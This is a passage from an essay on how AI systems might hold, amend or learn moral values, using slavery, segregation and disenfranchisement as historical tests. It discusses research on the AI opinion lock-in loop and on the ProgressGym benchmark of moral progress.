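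In 1950, 17 of the 48 states required segregated schools, and 13 states were enough to block a constitutional amendment. The Supreme Court didn't need those states' approval to rule against school segregation in *Brown*. An AI that accepted only amendments as changes to its anchor would have gone on defending segregation, while one that also accepted court rulings would have stopped in 1954.

Including everyone would have helped, though less than it might seem. If the enslaved 16.8% of the US population in 1800 had all voted for abolition, it would still have needed the votes of 40% of free people to win a simple majority and 70% to win a three-quarters majority. In the British Caribbean, where most people were enslaved, an equal vote would have ended slavery at once. In South Africa in 1950, a vote of all adults would very probably have rejected apartheid, but the white electorate had just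 chosen the party that promised it.

A high threshold also protects rights from a temporary majority. Builders could let a simple majority give people the vote but require three quarters to take it away. This would have protected Black voters in Louisiana in 1898 without making women's suffrage harder to win. It is a good rule, but it rests on the judgment that excluding people from political power is worse than including them, and the builders would have had to supply that judgment themselves. The rule also does nothing for animals or future people.

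Today, an AI's developers have the most direct power to amend its values. Tomašev and colleagues extend their model by giving every assistant a set of values written by its developer. In that version, the values of different communities grow more alike, even when the communities don't influence one another. A developer's statement of values can therefore act as an anchor for people who never agreed to it. Calling those values provisional helps only if somebody revises them, and the users whose values they affect may have no say in the revision.

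### People who learn their opinions from the machine

Amendment works best when people can change their minds independently of the AI they are voting on. An AI that people consult every day could weaken that independence even if it never blocked a reform. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which AI models learn opinions from people, repeat them back, and then learn the reinforced opinions.

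Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, who are all trying to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes measurements, tells the AI what they believe, and hears the AI's summary of what everyone believes. People treat the summary as new evidence, although their own earlier opinions are part of it, so they count the same evidence again and again. Let a be how much the AI trusts each person and b how much each person trusts the AI, where 1 means as much as they trust themselves. The group becomes confident of a false answer whenever

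(N − 1)·a·b > 1

With 100 people, this happens if both kinds of trust are just above 0.1. Below the threshold, everyone eventually finds the right answer. Qiu and colleagues note that people probably trust each source less as the group grows, so a large population doesn't guarantee lock-in.

They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model held opinions taken from an internet debate forum. Another copy summarized all the opinions and presented itself as an expert. On each of four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, initially divided opinions converged near one end of the scale. Copies of one model, instructed to trust an expert, may be much easier to sway than people.

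The evidence from real users is weaker. Qiu and colleagues examined a year of ChatGPT conversations by 167,062 people and measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in what the users wrote. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward after each of three model updates. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users, all six measures declined after updates, but only two declines were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and could not rule out other causes. For example, people may have settled on the uses for which the chatbot worked best without changing their opinions.

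If the loop is real, an amendment procedure could fail without anyone breaking its rules. A machine in 1800 that collected opinions from free Americans but not from enslaved people, and returned those opinions as expert advice, might have made slavery seem more widely accepted each year.

### Learning which way progress runs

Qiu had earlier led work on a possible remedy, teaching AI systems how moral views change. *ProgressGym* uses 18 language models, two for each century from the 13th to the 21st, to stand in for the people of the time. Unlike vintage language models, these are modern models that the researchers trained further on old text, so they probably retain much from their original training. Another modern model had also cleaned the old text and put it into modern English.

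A questionnaire converts each model's answers into 19 numbers covering matters such as fairness, loyalty and respect for authority. An AI then learns from each century's model in turn, and the researchers score it on three tasks. The first is to follow values as they change, and the second is to predict later values from earlier ones. In the third, the simulated people also learn from the AI, and its score depends on whether their values still end up close to those of later centuries.

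The researchers compared training the AI on the current century's preferences with extrapolating how preferences will change. For example, if people in one century prefer the first of two answers, recorded as −1, and people in the next prefer the second, recorded as +1, a straight line through those values gives +3 for the century after, a stronger preference for the second answer. The table shows the best result for each approach.

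| Task | Training on current preferences | Extrapolating | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following | 7.0 | 6.9 | 8 |
| Predicting | 31.7 | 31.3 | 45 |
| Changing together | 38.6 | 39.0 | 45 |

Extrapolation made almost no difference, even on the task designed to reward prediction. High scores are also less impressive because the models of different centuries gave similar answers to many of the moral questions. The researchers call the results exploratory and say their models capture historical values only weakly. So far, these results are little evidence that an AI can foresee moral change.

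#### Progress and mere change

Better predictions would not solve the main problem, because *ProgressGym* scores an AI on how close it comes to the values of later centuries, whatever those are. The researchers chose this to avoid building in their own view of which direction is right. But if slavery's defenders had won, the same scoring would reward an AI for predicting their values.

A machine that extrapolates can also make a bad trend worse. The number of Black voters registered in Louisiana fell so fast between 1896 and 1900 that a straight line through the two counts reaches zero about two months after the second. A machine that treated this trend as progress would have helped the state remove the few Black voters left. Builders in 1800 who extrapolated from the previous two centuries would have predicted a larger Atlantic slave trade.

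Distinguishing progress from change requires a standard that doesn't come from the trend. *Bounded Morality* (2026) defines moral progress as better performance on a fixed moral objective with the same resources. By that definition, an AI could recognize the disenfranchisement in Louisiana as a step backward if its objective gave weight to every person's vote. But the definition works with any objective, including a planter's, so somebody still has to choose the objective.

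A more modest approach looks at why opinions changed. A machine could give weight to changes that follow new evidence, as some of the opposition to the slave trade did, or that survive when more of the people affected have a say. It could ignore changes that one group forces on another, as in Louisiana. This test could have led the machine to ignore emancipation in the American South, which an army imposed on slaveholders, unless the machine also counted the force used every day to maintain slavery.

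Some moral changes have no earlier trend to study. *ProgressGym* describes this as a basic limit of its method, since new moral concepts seem to have driven much of past progress and a machine can't extrapolate a concept that nobody has had yet. The paper suggests that AI systems might help by reasoning about moral philosophy directly. Such a system might have given its builders in 1800 a new argument against slavery, but they already had several good ones, and most people with power had not acted on them.
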